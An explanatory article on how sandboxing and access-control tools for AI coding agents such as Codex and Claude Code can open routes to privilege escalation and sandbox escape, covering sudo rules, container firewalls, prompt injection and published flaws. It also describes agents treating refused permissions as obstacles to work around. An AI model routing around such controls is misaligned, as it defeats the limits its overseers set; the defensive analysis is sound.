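# Privilege escalation risks created by sandboxing and access-control tools for AI coding agents

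## What do root, sudo, setuid programs and sandboxes do?

A coding agent, such as Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex or Cursor, is an AI model and a surrounding program that together run commands and edit files on a computer. These agents often run on a developer's own laptop, next to private keys, saved passwords and unrelated projects. Many developers therefore put them in a sandbox, a restricted environment, enforced by the operating system, that limits which files and network addresses a process can reach. Building a sandbox sometimes takes administrator rights. The sandboxing tool may then leave a component on the machine that has more rights than the agent or its user, and a flaw or careless setting in that component can let the agent gain those rights. This is called privilege escalation, gaining rights that the account or process was not meant to have.

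Most of the machinery involved is much older than coding agents, and one important piece dates from 1973.

### What a program inherits

Every running program, or process, has an identity, which the operating system checks whenever the process tries to open a file. On Linux this identity is mainly a numeric user ID and a set of numeric group IDs. A new process gets copies of these IDs from the process that started it, according to *credentials(7)* in the Linux manual pages. When a developer logs in and opens a terminal, the terminal has the developer's user ID, and so do the agent started there and every test runner, package installer and script that the agent starts. If the developer can delete a folder of family photographs, so can the agent. David Wiesen, in *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows*, an engineer's account of work at OpenAI, writes that Codex runs with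 a real user's permissions and, without further limits, "can do everything the user can do".

Group IDs matter as much as the user ID. Administrators often give people access to a system service by adding them to a group, and an agent inherits the group memberships of the user who runs it.

Root is the Linux and macOS account that is exempt from ordinary permission checks. For example, root can read a user's private letters, while a colleague who tried to open them would get an error message. The Windows counterpart is an administrator or the SYSTEM account.

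Few jobs need all of that power. Since version 2.2, Linux has divided it into separable parts called capabilities. The security documentation for Docker, which runs software in containers, gives the example of a web server that needs one capability to listen on a network port numbered below 1024 and can do without the rest of root's rights. According to the Linux manual page *capabilities(7)*, the aim is to limit the damage from an attack, since an attacker who takes over a program with one or two capabilities can do less harm than one who takes over the same program running as root.

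A helper that holds only one capability may be nearly harmless or very close to root, depending on the capability. CAP_SYS_ADMIN covers so many operations that the same manual page says it can plausibly be called "the new root". Columbia University's lecture slides *Privileged Programs* also warn that one privilege often implies another. For instance, a process that can ignore write protection can alter a program that a more powerful user will later run.

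### Borrowing root's rights

Ordinary users sometimes need some of root's powers. O'Reilly's *SUID and SGID* gives the example of changing a password. The new password has to go into a system file, but a user who could write to that file directly could also change everyone else's password. Unix handles this with the setuid bit, a mark on a program file that makes the program run with its owner's rights, whoever starts it. The password program belongs to root, so it runs as root, checks which user started it, and changes only that user's entry. A setuid helper is any program that works this way, usually with root as the owner.

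Dennis Ritchie, one of the creators of Unix, invented setuid in 1973. The Columbia University slides describe it as a major step towards least privilege, the principle that nothing should hold more rights than its job requires, but also as a serious security risk if used carelessly. It is hard to use safely because the person who starts a setuid program also supplies its input and much of the state it runs with, including open files, limits on file size, and environment variables, which are named settings that programs read when they start. A password program that inherits a file-size limit of zero, for example, could fail halfway through updating the password file, and its author has to foresee this and every similar problem.

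In 1984, Fred Grampp and Robert Morris, quoted in the slides, estimated that most Unix systems needed perhaps a dozen setuid programs, not counting games. The slides' example Linux machine had eighteen, mostly for attaching external devices or editing account records.

One of the eighteen is sudo, which lets a permitted user run a command as root or another user. According to the Linux manual pages' *sudo(8)*, a policy, normally a file of rules, determines what is permitted. Each rule is a line of configuration that lets a named user run certain commands as another user, usually root. The sample rules in the sudo manual that Arch Linux publishes let secretaries run the commands that manage the printers, and let anybody on three named machines mount or unmount a CD-ROM without typing a password. Where a rule does require a password, sudo by default doesn't ask for it again in that terminal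 for five minutes. Rules that don't require a password are convenient for software that works unattended, since nobody is there to type one.

Any Linux process can switch this borrowing off for itself by setting a flag called no_new_privs. Its child processes inherit the flag, and nothing can unset it. The Linux kernel documentation's *No New Privileges Flag* explains that once the flag is set, the setuid bit no longer changes a program's user ID. People mostly come across the flag when they run sudo inside a container that sets it, and sudo stops with a message that the flag prevents it from running as root.

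However, the flag only limits what a process can gain by starting a program. A process can still use privileges it already holds, and the flag doesn't restrict a privileged program that is already running elsewhere on the machine and accepts requests.

### Namespaces, containers and the daemon

Background services are an old alternative to setuid programs. The caller sends a request, and the service, which has the necessary rights, carries it out. For coding agents, the most important of these services is the container daemon.

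A Linux namespace gives a group of processes its own view of some resource. For example, two web servers in separate network namespaces can both listen on port 80 without conflict. A container is roughly a group of processes with its own set of namespaces and limits on its memory and processor time.

A user namespace has its own set of user IDs, which lets an ordinary user hold root-like rights only inside an isolated environment. According to the Linux manual page *user_namespaces(7)*, a process can have an ordinary user ID outside the namespace and root's user ID, 0, inside it. The process then has full privileges over whatever the namespace governs and none over anything else. For example, a user can give the environment its own computer name and change it as root would, without affecting the real machine's name. The user can't set the system clock, because it belongs to the whole machine.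 Since Linux 3.8, the kernel has allowed unprivileged processes to create user namespaces.

Docker creates containers through a daemon, a background service that runs as root unless someone has chosen Docker's rootless mode. When a developer types a command to start a throwaway test database, a small client program passes the request to the daemon, which builds the container. Docker warns that only trusted users should control the daemon, since it can give a container unrestricted access to files on the host, the machine on which the containers run. Ordinary file permissions determine who can send requests to the daemon. If they give access to a group the developer belongs to, the developer's agent has access too.

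The Columbia University slides compare this arrangement with setuid. A caller who can only send messages cannot tamper with the privileged program's execution environment, which removes a whole class of security problems. However, the service's author is in effect writing a network server, and experience shows that those are hard to get right.

### What a sandbox adds

The permission checks described so far depend on which user owns the process. A sandbox adds limits that apply even when that user is allowed to do more. According to Wiesen, Codex by default can read files almost anywhere but can write only in the project folder, and it has no internet access unless the user grants it. The operating system applies these limits to each command as it starts and to every further process that the command starts. The sandbox uses Seatbelt on macOS and a program such as bubblewrap on Linux.

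The alternative to a sandbox is to have the user approve each action. In *An Introduction to AI Coding Agent Security*, Plaskett (2026) names user fatigue as a major concern with this approach, because people who see too many prompts may approve them without reading them. Sandboxes exist partly to reduce the number of prompts, but some products leave them off by default. When Plaskett reviewed the products in May 2026, the desktop version of Cursor had its sandbox on by default on macOS, while the command-line version of Claude Code had its sandbox off by default and relied on permission prompts. Even when turned on, a sandbox typically covers the shell commands an agent runs but may not cover some of the agent's other tools.

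### Escape and escalation

A program escapes a sandbox when it acts outside the sandbox's limits. Privilege escalation means gaining higher rights, and either can happen without the other.

OpenAI's first prototype of a Windows sandbox for Codex shows how a program could escape a sandbox without escalating its privileges. The designers wanted the sandbox to work without administrator rights, so they couldn't install firewall rules. Instead, they set environment variables that sent the traffic of cooperative programs to a dead address. A program that ignored the variables and opened its own connection would have reached the internet, but it would not have gained any right that the ordinary user who started it lacked. Wiesen calls the protection "advisory" and adds that plenty of well-meaning software would also have got past it by not reading the variables.

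A program can escalate its privileges without leaving its container. Suppose a web application runs in a container under an ordinary account, and a bug lets it become root there. It now has rights it was not meant to have and can rewrite the container's system files. By default, Docker withholds many capabilities from a container's root, so it cannot, for example, load kernel modules. According to Docker's documentation, this makes it "much harder" for an intruder who becomes root in the container to do serious damage or reach the host.

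Root in a container is therefore less powerful than root on the host, and how much less depends on configuration. Docker can map the container's root to an ordinary user ID on the host, but it leaves that option off by default. Without the mapping, the reduced set of capabilities and the private views separate the container's root from the host's. Docker's documentation lists incomplete isolation through those defaults as a primary risk, particularly in combination with a kernel flaw. A process that is root only in its own user namespace remains an ordinary user outside it, and because the kernel granted that status deliberately, no escalation has taken place.

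Vendors' terms can be misleading. Plaskett uses "sandbox escalation" for the process by which a user approves running a command outside the sandbox. If the user really consents, this is neither a sandbox escape nor a privilege escalation.

The worst outcome is that a sandboxed process escapes the sandbox and gains root's power in a single step. This happens when it gets a component running as root outside the sandbox to act on its behalf.

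### The confused deputy

*The Confused Deputy* (Norm Hardy, 1988) describes how a component can be led to do this. Its "nearly true story" took place about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time. A compiler there kept usage statistics in the system directory where it was stored, so the operators had given it permission to write to any file in that directory. The directory also held the company's billing records. Users could name a file to receive optional debugging output. One user named the billing file, which the user had no permission to write to, and the compiler used its own permission to overwrite it.

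Lecture slides from Aarhus University (2023) explain why several obvious fixes work poorly. The compiler could refuse to write outside the user's current directory, but people have good reasons to put output elsewhere. It could refuse to write to the system directory, but the compiler may be older than that directory, and some users may properly need to write there. It could refuse to write to the billing file, but there may be other sensitive files beside it, and enforcing access control is hardly a compiler's job. Hardy traced the problem to the compiler's authority "stemming from two sources", the user who started it and the operators who had licensed it to write in the directory. When the compiler opened a file, nothing recorded which authority it was using.

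A confused deputy is a privileged program that is led to use its rights for someone who lacks them. Setuid helpers, commands run under a sudo rule and container daemons can all become confused deputies, because each accepts instructions from a caller with fewer rights. A sandbox tool's helper that runs as root and takes a folder name from the agent's side of the boundary is in the same position as the Tymshare compiler. It can act for the wrong party even if it has no bug in the usual sense and does exactly what its author wrote.

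### Three sources of trouble

A coding agent may use such a component by mistake. For example, it might misjudge what a folder contains and empty it with a command that happens to run as root.

An agent may also act on hostile text. It reads web pages, bug reports and comments in other people's code, any of which can contain instructions that the model follows as if its user had given them. This is called prompt injection. Plaskett counts an agent's tools among its largest attack surfaces for this reason, and notes that once the model has issued a dangerous call, the program around the model has to stop it.

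The remaining source is an agent pursuing a legitimate task, with no error or attacker involved. When it runs into a refused permission or a blocked download, it treats the barrier as another obstacle to finishing the task and looks for a way around it, much as it would with a failing test.

Permission checks give the same result for the developer, the developer's agent, and that agent under the influence of a malicious web page, because all three run under the same user ID. Sudo, for example, looks up the caller's user ID and compares the command with its rules. A route to root that is open to one of them is therefore open to the others, but they are not equally likely to use it. A mistaken agent has to find the route by accident, whereas an attacker who knows of it can put directions in the injected text. An agent working around an obstacle will find it only if it is capable enough to search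 for it.

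## Why does confining a coding agent need elevated rights?

Operating systems usually let a process give up some of its own rights without an administrator's approval. They require approval for changes that could affect other people or programs on the machine, such as adding a user account or firewall rule. A sandbox only takes rights away, so in principle an ordinary user could always build one, but in practice this depends on what the operating system offers. macOS can apply a set of limits to a process and everything it starts. Linux can do much the same, with some complications. Windows had nothing comparable that suited coding agents when OpenAI built its sandbox there, and the closest tools changed machine-wide settings.

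### What each operation requires

On Linux, a sandboxing program can hide files from an agent by building a new file tree that omits them. It mounts the directories the agent may see, attaching each at a chosen place in the tree as read-only or writable. The kernel reserves mounting for processes with CAP_SYS_ADMIN, even if nobody else will see the new tree. Otherwise, an ordinary user could mount forged system files and then start a setuid program, such as the password program, which would run as root and rely on those files. The kernel does let ordinary users mount directories inside their own user namespace, because a setuid program there cannot gain root's rights over the real machine.

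On macOS, the kernel enforces the Seatbelt sandbox by checking each file access against a profile, a list of rules attached to the process, so the sandbox doesn't need to mount anything. On Windows, every file and folder has an access-control list, which names the users and groups that may read or write it. People can edit the lists on their own folders without administrator rights, so a tool they run can too. But editing them changes the permissions on the real files, and Wiesen notes that it can be slow in a large project.

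Filtering network traffic on Linux normally requires CAP_NET_ADMIN, the capability that covers the firewall and other network settings. A sandbox can avoid needing a filter by running the command in a new network namespace, which starts with no outside connection. On macOS, Seatbelt can block connections through the same profile that restricts file access. On Windows, adding a firewall rule generally requires administrator rights.

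Some designs also run the agent's commands under a different user account. A Linux process needs root privileges or a specific capability to switch to another user's ID. An ordinary Windows process can start a program as another user if it has that user's password, but an administrator has to create the account first.

| Operation | macOS | Linux | Windows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hide files or block writes | No elevation, with Seatbelt | No elevation inside a user namespace; otherwise root or CAP_SYS_ADMIN | No elevation for the user's own folders |
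| Limit the network | No elevation, with Seatbelt | No elevation for an empty network namespace inside a user namespace; CAP_NET_ADMIN for a packet filter | Administrator, for a firewall rule |
| Switch user | Root | Root or the matching capability | Administrator to create the account, then its password |

### Seatbelt, bubblewrap and packet filters

Both Codex and Claude Code use Seatbelt on macOS. It comes with the system and, according to OpenAI's *Sandbox*, a documentation page for Codex, works without any installation. According to Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code, Seatbelt by default blocks every connection except the one to a proxy, a program that runs outside the sandbox and passes traffic on. The proxy compares each requested hostname with a list of allowed domains. It can run as the ordinary user because it only has to accept or refuse the requests it receives. Developers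 can therefore control access to individual websites without a firewall rule.

On Linux, both products use bubblewrap, which a developer installs through the system's package manager. Installing it requires sudo only because the package manager writes to system directories. Bubblewrap can then run as an ordinary user and build the sandbox in a user namespace. If Codex finds no installed copy, it uses a bundled helper, which also works without root as long as the system lets ordinary users create user namespaces. Some systems, including recent versions of Ubuntu, restrict this, so an administrator may also have to load a security profile that exempts bubblewrap.

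Installing bubblewrap as root also prevents the agent from modifying the program that confines it. Codex uses the first copy of bubblewrap on the search path, the list of directories where the system looks for programs, and some of those directories may be writable. According to Windows Forum's *Codex CLI 0.162.0 Hardens Linux Sandbox and Fixes Windows PowerShell Issues* (2026), the October release stopped writable copies of bubblewrap from weakening sandbox setup. A tampered copy that runs as an ordinary user could let an agent escape its sandbox but wouldn't give it root access.

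Claude Code's Linux sandbox puts each command in a network namespace with no connection to the real network, and a small relay program carries traffic to the proxy. Programs find the proxy through environment variables. Programs that ignore those variables, including plain SSH and most database drivers, cannot connect to any host, even one the user has allowed, which is inconvenient but safe.

Bubblewrap fails to start in a container without extra privileges because it cannot set up a fresh view of the running processes. Claude Code has a weaker mode that reuses the container's existing view, which lets sandboxed commands see information about other processes. Anthropic advises using this mode only where the container already provides enough isolation.

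Another option is to run the whole agent in a container and filter the container's traffic. Anthropic offers a development container with a firewall script for this. The container also confines Claude Code's file tools and helper processes, which the built-in sandbox doesn't do.

Installing a packet filter inside a container requires the CAP_NET_ADMIN capability, which Docker withholds by default. Whoever starts the container has to add it, and a privileged process then has to install the rules. A process that can add a rule can generally delete it too, so the agent must not be able to use the capability. Running the agent as an ordinary user prevents that only if the user has no way to gain root privileges, such as a sudo rule someone added so that the firewall script could run.

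Claude Code has no sandbox on native Windows, so commands run unconfined there. Anthropic recommends running Claude Code inside WSL2, Microsoft's Linux environment for Windows. OpenAI instead built a sandbox for native Windows.

### Codex on Windows without elevation

When Wiesen joined the Codex team in September 2025, Windows users could either approve nearly every command or let Codex run without restrictions. OpenAI published his account on 13 May 2026, according to Vaughan (2026) in *Inside the Codex Windows Sandbox*. The account starts with the Windows features his team considered and rejected.

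AppContainer, the native Windows sandbox for applications, provides strong isolation, but it suits programs whose needs are known in advance. A coding agent may start a shell, Git, Python, a package manager or almost any other program. Windows Sandbox runs a disposable virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own copy of Windows. It would have cut the agent off from the developer's actual files and tools, and the Home edition of Windows doesn't include it.

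The team also looked at integrity levels, which stop a less trusted process from writing to more trusted files. Codex could have run at the low level, in a project folder also marked low, without administrator rights. But every other low-integrity process on the machine could then have written to the project too.

The team's first working prototype combined two other Windows features, security identifiers (SIDs) and write-restricted tokens. A SID is the label Windows uses for a user or group in access-control lists, though software can create one that belongs to no real user. A write-restricted token is a set of credentials for a process. Windows allows the process to write only if both the developer's account and at least one SID on a separate list attached to the token have permission.

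Codex created a SID for the sandbox and gave it write access to the project folder and any other folders the user had chosen. It denied the same SID write access to a few sensitive subfolders, including those for Git's data and Codex's settings. A sandboxed command could then edit the project's source code, but it would normally fail the second check if it tried to overwrite a letter in the developer's documents folder.

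The list attached to the token also includes Everyone, the Windows group that covers all users, so a folder that Everyone can write to passes the second check as well as the first. According to OpenAI's Codex documentation page *Windows*, Codex may warn about such folders because their permissions are too broad for the sandbox to protect them fully.

None of this needed an administrator, and neither did the "advisory" network block, which relied on environment variables. Claude Code's sandboxes on macOS and Linux set similar variables, but a program that ignores them there has no other route to the network. Under the Windows prototype, such a program could open a normal connection. Wiesen's team decided that this weakness justified dropping its goal of avoiding elevation.

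### Why Windows Firewall could not target the agent

Windows Firewall could have provided a real block, but none of its ways of selecting traffic let the team write a rule that covered only the commands Codex started.

In the prototype, the agent's commands ran as the developer, so a rule blocking that user would also have cut off the developer's web browser. A rule blocking Codex's own program file would have left Git and Python free to connect, and one blocking Python would also have cut off the developer's own Python scripts. Rules for particular ports or addresses would not have helped, since the aim was to stop the agent's processes from connecting anywhere.

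Only the made-up SID on their tokens distinguished the sandboxed processes. Windows Firewall cannot match a rule to that SID, so it could not distinguish a copy of Python started by the agent from one started by the developer.

OpenAI solved this by running the agent's commands under a different account. Codex now creates two local users, CodexSandboxOffline and CodexSandboxOnline. A firewall rule blocks all outgoing traffic from the first but not the second. Commands still run with a write-restricted token, so the file limits work much as before. But creating users and firewall rules requires administrator rights, so OpenAI calls the new design the elevated sandbox, although the agent's commands don't run with elevated rights.

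### The set-up program and the command runner

OpenAI put the administrative work in a separate set-up program. Windows shows its usual prompt for administrator approval when this program needs elevation, while the main Codex program still runs as the ordinary user. The set-up program creates the SID and the two accounts, adds the firewall rules or checks the existing ones, and stores the accounts' credentials.

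Codex keeps these credentials on the same machine, in a location the sandbox users cannot read, and encrypts them with the Windows Data Protection API, a built-in service for protecting secrets. OpenAI's documentation tells users never to include the contents of a folder named .sandbox-secrets in support requests, so the credentials are probably stored there. A sandboxed command that obtained them might be able to run programs as the user whose traffic the firewall doesn't block, although the credentials don't give administrator rights.

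Using separate accounts also restricted which files Codex could read. Codex is supposed to be able to read nearly everything the developer can, but Windows by default doesn't let one user read another's profile folder, which holds documents, downloads and settings. The set-up program therefore grants the sandbox users read access to the developer's profile and several system folders. This caused problems with SSH, which gives a warning if other users can read a private key. In February 2026, OpenAI stopped granting access to the folder that holds SSH keys and to a few other folders.

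Starting a command as the sandbox user was also harder than the team expected. Windows lets an ordinary process start a child with a restricted version of its own token, but starting one with another user's token can require a special privilege. Codex could log the sandbox user on and restrict the resulting token, but it couldn't reliably use that token to start a command.

The command runner gets around this without an administrator. Codex uses the stored credentials to start the runner as the sandbox user. The runner then makes a restricted version of its own token and uses it to start the requested command. The runner has fewer rights than the developer and does nothing else. In March 2026, OpenAI began placing a copy of the runner in a folder where the sandbox users can run it but not change it, because a command that could change the runner might remove the restrictions on later commands.

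The set-up may fail because the user declines the prompt, or because a company's policy forbids new local accounts, firewall changes or the type of logon that the sandbox users need. Codex can then fall back to the unelevated design, which OpenAI describes as weaker but still useful. A company that refuses elevation to protect its laptops may end up with an agent whose network block is easier to get around. Claude Code's default is riskier, since it runs commands with no sandbox if a required package such as bubblewrap is missing. An administrator can make it refuse to start instead.

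The set-up program also runs after the first installation. In a post on OpenAI's community forum, a user without administrator rights reported that Codex tried to start the program as a "refresh" before running a command. Windows required elevation, and the command never started.

A related forum report, *Codex Desktop for Windows*, lists a likely cause. On 20 May 2026, OpenAI merged a change that removed some embedded data from its Windows sandbox programs. Two days later, someone reported that Windows was mistaking the set-up helper for an installer, and Windows automatically tries to elevate installers. The forum report describes a different error at the same stage, and in that case Codex did not then run the command unsandboxed. These are individual users' accounts, but they suggest that the refresh was meant to run with ordinary rights and that a packaging change could turn a single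 approval into a repeated demand.

### What has changed since

In June 2026, Microsoft introduced Microsoft Execution Containers (MXC), a toolkit for running agents' code in isolation that begins to supply what Wiesen's team could not find (*Windows platform security for AI agents*, 2026). Microsoft released it as open source (Holmwood, *MXC Internals*, 2026). According to notes published by dsebastien, its default isolation method on Windows builds on AppContainer and needs Windows 11 version 24H2 or later, and the first stable release of MXC came in October.

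OpenAI has added MXC to Codex as another way to build the Windows sandbox. Navigara's *iceweasel-oai* (2026), a profile of one Codex developer, reproduces the descriptions of the main changes. Codex could run commands through MXC from 13 September 2026, and users could select it in their settings from 17 September. With MXC selected, Codex treats the sandbox as ready and doesn't show the older set-up prompts. On 22 September, OpenAI added an option, off by default, to prefer MXC wherever the machine supports it. Unless users turn it on, Codex keeps the configured sandbox and the older set-up.

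MXC could therefore remove the elevated set-up step for many people, but it allows connections in both directions between sandboxed commands and the host's loopback address, which programs on the same machine use to communicate. According to a change of 18 September, MXC cannot enforce Codex's setting for blocking these connections, so Codex allows local connections by default when it uses MXC.

Anthropic's documentation explains the danger of a similar macOS setting, which is off by default. A local service that doesn't require a password, such as a debugger, can act outside the sandbox on behalf of a sandboxed command. If the service runs as root or SYSTEM, it could become a confused deputy. Removing the sandbox's need for elevation doesn't remove the risk from privileged services already on the machine.

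MXC is also new. Microsoft first published the code as an early preview and warned developers to expect changes in the underlying sandboxes. OpenAI is still working on its sandboxes for macOS, Linux and Windows, and *Inside the Codex sandbox* (Bolin, 2026) covers each version separately.

### Published flaws in the Windows design

No one appears to have published an advisory on the elevated set-up program by early December 2026. This is only weak evidence that the program is sound, since it is fairly new and researchers may not have examined it closely. The publicly known flaws are in other parts of Codex.

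Cymulate, a security company, found a flaw in the named pipes that carry a command's input and output between Codex and its Windows sandbox. A named pipe is a channel between processes with its own access-control list, and Codex had given the Windows group Everyone full control of these pipes. Another ordinary user on the same Windows 10 or 11 machine could connect to them, forge a command's output, insert instructions for the model and steal the developer's OpenAI credentials. Cymulate rates the flaw's severity at 8.5 out of 10.

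This flaw let one user gain another user's access, which is a form of privilege escalation even though neither was an administrator. It also shows a drawback of splitting a program across accounts. Processes that run as different users need permission to communicate, and a developer who makes those permissions too broad can let in every other user on the machine.

Two records from OpenAI's 2026 disclosures concern hostile repositories (repositories are the project folders that developers download and open). MITRE's *CVE-2026-19591* (2026), an entry in the public catalogue of software flaws, describes an error in how Codex identified safe PowerShell commands. Codex interpreted some commands differently from PowerShell, so it could classify an unsafe command as safe.

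CERT.hr's *CVE-2026-19592* describes an error in how Codex collected information about a repository. Settings in an attacker's repository could make Git start a program outside the sandbox without asking the user. The program would run with the developer's rights, so the flaw allows a sandbox escape but does not itself give administrator rights. The escape could then help an attacker gain those rights if the developer has a sudo rule or access to a privileged service.

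### Set-up, each launch and standing privilege

The risk from a sandbox's elevated rights depends largely on when it uses them. If it needs them only during set-up, it has finished with them before the agent starts work. If it needs them every time it launches a command, something has to keep them ready, because nobody knows when the agent will run its next command. They are then close to standing privilege, which means rights that remain available while the agent works. The remaining protection is whatever stops the agent from using them for anything else.

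| Design | Elevated rights at set-up | Elevated rights at each launch | What remains while the agent works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seatbelt on macOS | None | None | No added privilege |
| Bubblewrap with user namespaces | To install the package and, on some systems, load a profile | None | No added privilege |
| Bubblewrap as a setuid helper | To install it as a program that runs as root | Root's rights while it builds the sandbox | A setuid program that the user can start |
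| Codex on Windows, unelevated | None | None | No added privilege, but a weak network block |
| Codex on Windows, elevated | To create accounts and firewall rules | None; Codex uses the sandbox user's password | Encrypted credentials for two accounts with limited rights |
| Codex on Windows with MXC | No elevated set-up by Codex | None by Codex | Access to local services |
| Packet filter inside a container | To give the container the network capability | Root's rights when the container starts, to install the rules | Any sudo rule or capability left in the container |
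| Containers from a root daemon | To install the daemon | The daemon's root rights for each new container | The daemon, if the agent can send it requests |

Codex's elevated Windows sandbox compares well here. It uses administrator rights to create safeguards that the agent cannot undo without those rights. A sandboxed command cannot delete the firewall rule, and the password that Codex uses at each launch belongs to an account with fewer rights than the developer's. An error in the set-up program could still be serious, but an attacker would need either to have someone approve running the program with elevated rights or to exploit something it had left behind.

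Designs that keep root's rights available on request leave the most privilege within an agent's reach. Examples are a container daemon and a container in which the agent's account can rerun the firewall script as root. In both cases, a privileged component continues to accept instructions while the agent works, and the agent may be able to send them.

A sandbox can block access to such a component. Bubblewrap, for example, sets the no_new_privs flag, so a sandboxed command can't gain privileges through a sudo rule. But in Claude Code's default configuration, the model may retry a failed command outside the sandbox, usually after the user or a separate AI model approves, and users can permanently exempt particular commands from it. These commands run with the developer's full access, so they can use the sudo rule.

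## When is a sudo rule for a sandbox safe?

A sudo rule can let an agent's account run a single program as root. The rule is safe only while the agent cannot influence what that program does, and the wording of the rule alone can't guarantee that. OpenAI had such a rule in a container for Codex until April 2025, when Michael Bolin worked out that the container didn't need it.

### The rule that Codex could do without

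OpenAI supplied a launch script that started Codex in a Docker container, where it ran as an ordinary user called node. Before Codex started, a second script set up a packet filter inside the container. The filter let Codex reach api.openai.com, the address of OpenAI's models, and blocked other outside connections.

Only root can install a packet filter, so the container had a sudo rule that let the node user run the firewall script as root without a password. The launch script used Docker to open a shell in the container as node, and that shell ran the firewall script with sudo.

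The rule remained after the firewall was up, which left a small standing privilege. Codex also ran as node, so it or any command it started could have run the script as root again at any point in the session.

Bolin found the sudo rule while reviewing someone else's proposed change. Docker can start a process in a running container as any user, including root. Bolin explains in *fix* (2025) that the launch script was already calling Docker from outside the container, so it could start the firewall script as root directly. Sudo had been needed only because the launch script first had Docker run the command as the user `node`.

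His change of 24 April 2025, number 627 in the Codex repository, deleted the sudo rule and stopped installing sudo in the container, so flaws in sudo itself no longer mattered there. It also set the firewall script's permissions so that only root could read or run it.

To test the result, Bolin rebuilt the container and asked Codex to fetch OpenAI's public website, which the firewall should have blocked. In some runs Codex didn't assume it had network access, and he had to prompt it further before it tried. When it did try, the connection failed, as he intended. This was a quick manual check of the firewall, and Bolin didn't test whether Codex could become root before or after the change. He called the rule unnecessary but didn't report that anyone had misused it.

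### Why the firewall kept working

The Linux kernel holds a container's packet filter and applies it to every connection, even if no one can still run the script that installed it. Codex ran as the user node, so it couldn't change the filter without first becoming root. Bolin's change removed Codex's only permitted way to start a program as root and left the filter in place.

Anyone who can send requests to the Docker daemon on the host can still act as root in the container. The developer already needed that access to start the container, so the change gave the developer no new power. An agent inside the container cannot reach the daemon unless someone has given the container a connection to it.

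A later version of OpenAI's launch script, *run_in_container.sh*, deletes the firewall script from the container after it has run. Developers can also choose which domains the firewall allows. Before Codex starts, the launch script checks that each domain name has a valid form and writes the list to a read-only file owned by root.

A later change by Thibault Sottiaux let Codex run in the container without its own sandbox. According to a comment that Sottiaux added in *fix*, this was because OpenAI considered the container "already sufficiently locked down". With Codex's sandbox off, this firewall was the only limit on the agent's network connections, and an agent that became root in the container could have removed it.

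Bolin's 2025 change covers one launch script, so it isn't evidence that every Codex container now avoids sudo. In April 2026 OpenAI added an optional container for customers, which *Containerized Development* (OpenAI, 2026) describes as a stricter setting for running Codex on a project. This container also installs a firewall at start-up and requires the same network capability, but the description doesn't explain how the firewall script gets root privileges.

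### Anthropic's development container

Anthropic's development container for Claude Code has much the same parts: an ordinary user called node, a firewall script and added network capabilities. A copy of its files saved in May 2026 has the same kind of sudo rule. The container's configuration file, *Claude Code Sandbox*, sets the firewall script to run through sudo each time the container starts and makes the editor wait for it to finish.

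The rule lets node run one script, identified by its full path, as root without a password. It doesn't let node open a root shell or install system packages. However, it doesn't list any arguments, the extra words a caller can type after a program's name. According to Arch Linux's *sudoers*, the manual for sudo's rule file, the caller can supply any arguments if the rule lists none. The rule also has no time limit, so the agent can run the script again long after start-up. If nothing the agent controls can alter what the script does, a second run should only rebuild the same firewall.

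Removing the rule may be harder here than it was for Codex. OpenAI wrote its own launch script and could tell Docker which user to start as. An editor such as VS Code normally starts Anthropic's container using the Dev Containers format, in which the start-up command runs inside the container as the developer's account, node. That account then needs some way to become root.

In November 2026, Anthropic's documentation still described the firewall script and the network capabilities but didn't mention the sudo rule, so the rule may have changed since May. Anthropic calls the container a working example rather than a maintained base image, and says Claude Code doesn't need the firewall script or the capabilities. A team with its own network controls can leave out both, and then doesn't need the sudo rule either.

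Teams that want the firewall are told to copy the configuration folder into their own project and adapt it, so a later correction to Anthropic's files wouldn't reach those copies automatically. The container that WorkBuddy documents for CodeBuddy Code, another coding agent, has the same three-file layout, with the same file names as Anthropic's.

Adapting the container can also widen the sudo rule. Classmethod's *methods to solve dev container sudo password problem* describes a case where sudo prompted for a password in a container using Anthropic's configuration. It suggests either letting the ordinary user run sudo without a password or logging in as root. It notes that Claude Code refuses to run as root in the mode that skips all permission prompts. Passwordless sudo doesn't prevent the ordinary user from using that mode.

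Claude Code's refusal therefore doesn't protect against an account that can become root at any time. Anthropic justifies skipping the prompts partly by saying that Claude Code runs as an ordinary user in the container. If a developer has given that user unrestricted sudo, the agent can do anything root can do there without a prompt, including switching off the firewall.

### Who can change the script?

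Sudo normally identifies a permitted program by its path. An agent that can edit the file at that path, or replace it because it can write to the folder, can choose what runs as root. Root should therefore own both the file and its folder, and no account the agent can use should have write access to either. A rule that names a folder instead of a file permits every program directly inside it, so anyone who can add a file to that folder can add a permitted program.

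Sudo can also check a program's digest, a short fingerprint calculated from the file's contents. The manual's example is a backup script in a folder that the operator can write to. If someone edits the script, the fingerprint no longer matches and sudo refuses to run it. But the manual warns that a user with write access may be able to swap the file after sudo checks it and before it starts. A digest is therefore useful as an extra check, but the file should still be one that the agent can't change.

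With a development container, there is usually a second copy of the script to protect. The running container uses the copy added when it was built, but the original is often in the project folder with the build instructions, and Claude Code can edit that folder. Anthropic's *Development containers* warns, when discussing company policy files, that anyone who can write to the repository can change or remove a step in those instructions. An edited firewall script or a wider sudo rule would not affect the current container but would take effect at the next rebuild.

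The security company Trail of Bits has a template for Claude Code, *devcontainer setup*, that mounts the container's configuration folder read-only, with the stated aim of preventing container escape. The agent can then work on the rest of the project without being able to rewrite its own container's configuration.

### Who controls its inputs?

A script that nobody can alter may still do harm if the caller can choose what it works on, which is the confused deputy problem again. The caller's most obvious influence is through arguments. A sudo rule can forbid them altogether or list exactly which ones are allowed.

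Rules that use wildcards, characters that stand for any text, are easy to get wrong. Sudo joins all the arguments into one line before comparing them with the rule, so a wildcard can match a space and the start of another argument. In the manual's example, a rule meant to let operators read a set of log files also lets them add a second file to the command, such as the one that holds the system's password hashes. Since version 1.9.10, sudo has also accepted regular expressions, a more exact notation for text patterns, which can exclude spaces. For anything complicated, Arch Linux recommends checking the arguments in a separate script instead of in the rule.

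The files a script reads are inputs too. If a firewall script reads a list of permitted domains, an agent that can edit the list can open the firewall without changing the script. OpenAI's list is read-only, which prevents this. The starting folder can matter as well, because by default sudo runs a program in the caller's current folder. A script that refers to a file by name, without a folder, will look for it there and may find one that the agent wrote. Since sudo 1.9.3, a rule can specify the starting folder.

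### What environment does it start with?

Environment variables were one of the problems with setuid programs, and sudo has to handle them for every program it starts. By default, it discards most of the caller's variables and builds a small new set. If an administrator turns this off, sudo removes only the variables listed as dangerous. The manual advises against this because nobody can list every variable that might be dangerous to some program.

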